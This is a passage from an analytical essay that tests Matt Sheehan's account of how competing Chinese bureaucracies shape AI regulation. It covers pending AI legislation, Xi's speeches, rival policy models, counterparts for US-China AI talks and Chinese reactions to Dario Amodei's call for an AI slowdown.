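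The plans for 2026 are more ambitious but still vague. 李 (2026), in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, quotes two work plans published on 11 May. In one, the State Council calls for faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation. In the other, the legislature asks the relevant bodies to get on with research and drafting, and says it will review a bill only if circumstances allow. People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026) lists ten bills for the legislature's August session, on subjects from farmland to bankruptcy, but none on AI. On 3 November, with no law yet in place, an NDRC official again promised to speed up the legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

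Some Chinese scholars present the wait as deliberate. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a China Daily interview with two legal scholars, argues that narrow rules suit a technology with such varied uses, and that a general law should follow once conditions are ready. A law written too early would be too general to be much use. The case is reasonable, but it comes three years after the State Council first announced a law, so it may partly be an explanation after the fact.

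Shenzhen and Shanghai passed local AI laws in 2022, and according to Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), at least eight more provinces and cities were drafting their own in 2026. These laws are mainly meant to promote the industry, but they also add duties that national rules don't yet specify. Hangzhou's draft, for example, contains a provision to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for layoffs. Zhang Linghan, one of the scholars Sheehan recommended following, told Liaowang that local governments were using these laws to explore the way for national legislation.

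There are a few hints that the NDRC could lead on a national law. Its spokesman had already promised faster progress in July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, and the official who explained Hangzhou's draft to Liaowang works for the city's development and reform commission. But the NDRC made both its promises at press conferences that also covered other subjects, and the justice minister had said much the same in March. If an official draft appears, the agency that presents it to the legislature will be much better evidence.

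## Testing the argument against its strongest objections

Sheehan never sets the argument out as a list, but it depends on four premises:

1. China's top leaders have not written the AI rules in detail.
2. The bodies below them want different things.
3. Competition among those bodies changes what the rules contain.
4. Outsiders can see enough of this to learn something useful.

Some of these could be true and others false. Ministries might quarrel constantly, for example, while the leadership's priorities settled every outcome anyway.

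### Xi's part in the rules

Xi has spent more than a decade concentrating power, and he has decided the details of some policies himself. Sheehan's 2023 paper gives the strongest examples against his own view. Xi gave feedback on the ministries' plans for a crackdown on private tutoring. He decided to cancel the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of its affiliate Alibaba, criticised the government. He personally tied himself to the zero-COVID policy, which kept major cities in lockdown for months. If Xi involved himself in tutoring policy, it seems odd that he would leave AI to mid-level officials.

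Sheehan replies that the AI rules lack the usual signs of Xi's intervention. State media often report that Xi has directed a policy, but as of 2023 they had not said so about the AI regulations. Xi also tends to take a hard line on complicated trade-offs, whereas many provisions in the AI rules come from scholars and think tanks.

The lack of a hard line in the chatbot rules is weak evidence that Xi did not direct them, because he may not always prefer the stricter option. In 2023 the leadership wanted Chinese AI companies to catch up with American ones, so an instruction from Xi could easily have made the rules softer. The silence of state media about any role for Xi is better evidence, since they have strong reasons to give him credit.

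That silence partly ended in July 2026, when Xinhua, the state news agency, published an article whose headline credits Xi with guiding the "development and governance" of AI. The article covers his speeches, three five-year plans, the AI+ programme and China's international initiatives, but none of the regulations on algorithms, deep synthesis or chatbots. The omission supports Sheehan only modestly, because Xinhua had little reason to discuss domestic rules in an article previewing an international conference.

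AI has more political weight than it did in 2023. In 2025 the Politburo, the party's group of top leaders, held a study session on AI, where Xi said the leadership had "completed top-level design" (translation by CSET, the Georgetown research centre). Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in a DigiChina forum that such sessions let Xi signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. On 8 July 2026 Xi warned the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from saying AI might go wrong to saying it is going wrong.

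Later that month Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, calls it Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. The speech still left a lot for officials to work out. For example, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that worries about AI causing human extinction, took this to mean AI escaping human control in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Sheehan is more cautious, because Chinese officials have used similar language about state control of technology and about industrial systems going wrong. A DigiChina forum called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubted that China's leaders meant what safety researchers abroad mean by the phrase.

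Sheehan expects people across the system to quote Xi's speech in support of their own goals, in everything from regulatory fights to grant applications. More attention from Xi can therefore lead to more disagreement within the bureaucracy.

The first premise still holds for the text of the rules, but an emergency could quickly make it false. Xi took charge of COVID policy and stopped the Ant listing after a public challenge from a billionaire. A serious AI accident or mass layoffs might lead him to intervene in AI policy too. Early signs would include state media crediting Xi with a particular rule or regulators skipping the usual public draft.

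### Different aims or a division of labour

The second premise is the easiest to support, because the CAC's job is to control content and the NDRC's is to promote growth. Rivalries between government bodies extend to conferences. The CAC has run the World Internet Conference since 2014, while Shanghai's government leads the World AI Conference with help from the foreign ministry. Sheehan believes this affects how other ministries take part.

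A sceptic could answer that Xi arranged these differences himself. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design", arguing that Xi has divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it to one chain of command. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, sits above the CAC. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, and another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, industry. If that is right, the competition exists because Xi finds it useful, and he could end it.

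The premise still holds, because officials who compete with Xi's permission still compete and still send him different advice. But it does mean that quarrels between ministries are not a sign of a weak leader.

### Confidence, growth and the ministries

The best challenge to the third premise comes from a paper Sheehan co-wrote with Singer, which explains the swings in China's AI policy by how confident the leadership feels about Chinese technology and how well the economy is doing. In their account, leaders regulate lightly and use technology to drive growth when they feel behind, then reassert control when they feel strong.

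| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Roughly level with the United States | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020 and 8.4 percent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first binding AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment above 21 percent in mid-2023 | Softer rules |
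| Since early 2025 | Confident, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model | Weak | Some new controls, direction unclear |

On this account, the ministries seem to carry out policy more than they shape it. Singer and Sheehan write that the party "empowered" the NDRC, which suggests that the leaders changed their priorities first and then chose an agency that suited them. If so, someone who knew the leadership's mood could predict policy without studying the bureaucracy.

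But the account fits its own evidence less well than the paper suggests. Singer and Sheehan say that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, yet their figures for the first period show steady growth alongside a sense of being behind. The crackdown also began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3 percent. Confidence fits all three completed periods, while growth fits only one or two. That is weak support for a theory, since Singer and Sheehan already knew how each period ended. For the period since 2025, when the two factors point in opposite directions, the account gives no clear forecast.

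The chatbot rules are a better test, because the CAC's habits conflicted with the leadership's priorities. By April 2023 ChatGPT had been out for more than four months and the economy was in trouble. If the leaders' mood had determined policy directly, the CAC's draft should already have been lenient. Instead, the CAC proposed requirements that were impossible to meet, then softened the text by July after experts and companies objected. The choice of drafting agency clearly affected the draft, although the final version moved closer to what the leadership's priorities would predict.

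Confidence or growth also cannot explain why a regulation about news feeds protects delivery riders. The leadership's priorities probably explain most of the rules' strictness, while people lower down explain more of their content. That influence on content is enough to make the method useful to a company that has to comply. The evidence that ministries matter in their own right would be stronger if two agencies regulated much the same thing at the same time, one strictly and one leniently.

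### Pyramids and provinces

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang offers another model in *High Wire* (2024). Zhang describes China's regulation of technology as a pyramid, with the top leaders above the agencies, and companies and their users below. In this model, agencies matter mostly because they overreact. They regulate loosely while the leaders favour an industry, rush to prove their zeal once the leaders turn against it, and ease off after the damage becomes obvious.

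Zhang's model explains the crackdown on internet companies better than Sheehan's does. It can account for several agencies acting against the same companies within months of each other, but it is less useful for tracing where a particular clause came from. The two disagree partly because they studied different cases. Zhang worked mainly from the platform crackdown, which included the Ant listing that Xi personally stopped, while Sheehan studied rules that Xi apparently had little to do with.

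The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a commentary on China's industrial policy for AI, puts more weight on central direction combined with competition between provinces. Singer and Sheehan give some evidence for this model. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and the 2017 plan redirected that system towards AI. Liaoning Province responded to AI+ with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. The model is probably better than Sheehan's for questions about who builds and pays for AI, but it can't explain why a platform has to let users turn off recommendations.

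The development side may also be becoming more centralised. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is a top priority within an "increasingly centralized" planning system. Sheehan's 2026 guide partly supports this, describing the revival of the Central Science and Technology Commission as a shift of science policy from government to party. Anyone who applies Sheehan's account of content rules to research funding will probably overrate the scholars' influence and underrate the party's.

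### What outsiders can see

The fourth premise is the weakest. Sheehan describes parts of the 2026 guide as "(informed) speculation," and several of its most interesting claims rest on what people in China told him. Readers can't check who these people are, how many there are or how they know. The mixed record of his 2023 forecasts also suggests limits to what an outsider can infer.

Researchers do sometimes learn things from private conversations that they don't find in documents. In aiproem's *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, a podcast interview, Sheehan describes informal exercises in which Chinese and American policy specialists rank the risks of AI. In early 2024 the Chinese participants ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven. About a year later, some of them told him that thinking in China had changed a lot. A couple of contacts pointed to an incident in Wuhan that he had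 missed completely. A taxi company there had published an open letter against ride-hailing and self-driving cars, and a few days later a driverless taxi run by Baidu hit a pedestrian.

Public evidence then partly confirmed what the contacts had said. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds the same concern in state media and policy documents. Labour mediation bodies have also declared that an employer can't legally dismiss someone just because AI can do the job. Sheehan is less certain that the concern reaches the top, and says only that it does "as best as we can tell".

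A bigger problem is that the people willing to meet an American researcher may have little say in decisions. Advisers are likely to notice when a rule reflects their advice, but may never learn why a party official rejected the rest of it. Relying on their accounts would make outside experts look more influential than they are.

Asia Society's guide to the same system agrees with Sheehan's on most of the main bodies, but their agreement adds only a little confidence because the two guides are not independent. Sheehan recommends another Asia Society project on Chinese politics in his guide and says he has learned a lot from it.

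### Choosing counterparts for talks

Sheehan's 2026 guide is the most practical use of the approach so far. After Xi met US President Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In the guide, Sheehan tried to work out whom the American side should ask to meet.

| Subject of the talks | Best Chinese counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and standards for advanced models | The CAC and its technical bodies | Little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
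| AI policy as a whole | The NDRC | Its coordinating role is informal |
| The scientific direction of AI and its long-term effects | MOST | Only an indirect role in domestic regulation |
| Industrial uses and their standards | MIIT | None given |
| International governance | The foreign ministry and a party commission on foreign affairs | According to Asia Society, the ministry lacks the technical capacity and rank to direct the other bodies |

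The NDRC is also Sheehan's first choice to lead the delegation. It has close ties to He Lifeng, the vice premier who already handles economic talks with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If the foreign ministry led instead, he would expect it to use its arms control department.

It is unclear how much this map would have helped at the AI talks the United States and China held in Geneva in May 2024. The foreign ministry led for China, but MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT also attended, so nearly every body in the table was already represented. The talks still stalled. Singer and Sheehan say that the Americans brought technical specialists to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation was more focused on foreign affairs and had other priorities. The map is therefore more useful for deciding who should lead each conversation than for deciding whom to invite. Even then, as Sheehan points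 out, China chooses its own delegation. He also admits that he has never arranged official talks.

Sheehan also finds, more generally, that the Chinese officials readiest to engage often lack power, while the powerful ones often lack the experience or inclination to engage. Asia Society identifies a similar "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test advanced models can't decide policy. It finds the same gap in Washington, where the government's main centre for testing models can't stop a company releasing one. The problem may therefore have less to do with China's system than with how any government deals with a new technology. Even so, American officials who explain a new risk to Chinese diplomats also need to find out whether the message will reach the CAC.

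### Reactions to a proposed slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that companies should slow the development of advanced AI. It also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

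Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry responded too. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that both presidents had "rejected the idea", citing Guo's remarks for the Chinese side. But Guo was criticising how Americans talk about AI, and a spokesman's remark is weak evidence of what Xi had decided.

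*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) separates these responses from the wider debate. Sheehan and Zhuang trace the phrase "Cold War script" to the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, and find that the official criticism was mostly about how Amodei and others describe China. They argue that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the party, the party will always respond to the attack.

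The timing supports this. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies also said that safety might require a slowdown. Chinese media gave them some coverage, but the government made no statement. Amodei's essay differed because it came with demands aimed at China, though it may also just have attracted more attention. The state press didn't deny the risks either. Chen's (2026) *Global Times* article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, attacked American attitudes but also quoted an expert who said that no winner could escape AI's dangers.

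Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Some Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. In private, some influential policy specialists expressed growing concern about advanced AI and some interest in slowing it. Readers can't check those conversations, and Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community is "in no way embracing" the idea. Scepticism about AI can also have different causes. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes Chinese critics who think the technology is overhyped. Someone who expects little from AI has no obvious reason to slow it down.

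Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. The difference between scepticism and rejection matters because of this argument. Sheehan and Zhuang weaken the claim that China won't slow down, but they don't show that China would agree to anything.

The obvious objection is that only official positions bind the Chinese government. The foreign ministry speaks for China, so an American negotiator would be wrong to rely on a professor in Beijing who privately likes the idea of a slowdown but can't commit the government to one.

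The best reply is that official positions sometimes begin with people who can't commit the government to anything. In his notes on the Shanghai speech, Sheehan traces the standard Chinese phrase about keeping AI under human control. He believes it first appeared in 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee attached to MOST. Two years later it was in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched, and in 2026 Xi used it in Shanghai. This is a single phrase, picked out after it had succeeded, and adopting a phrase is much easier than slowing an industry. But anyone who ignored the committee in 2021 because it had no authority would have missed where the language came from.

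The foreign ministry's position is also less binding than the objection assumes. The ministry speaks for China abroad, but Asia Society's guide says it can't direct the CAC, the NDRC or MIIT, the agencies that would have to make Chinese companies slow down.

Official language has already changed since September. In November, an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). But the article didn't call for a slowdown and may not signal a change of policy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators were still mainly concerned with political content, and judged that proposals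 about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress. The official position is the safer guide for talks in the next few months, while the policy community is more useful for guessing what that position might be in two or three years.
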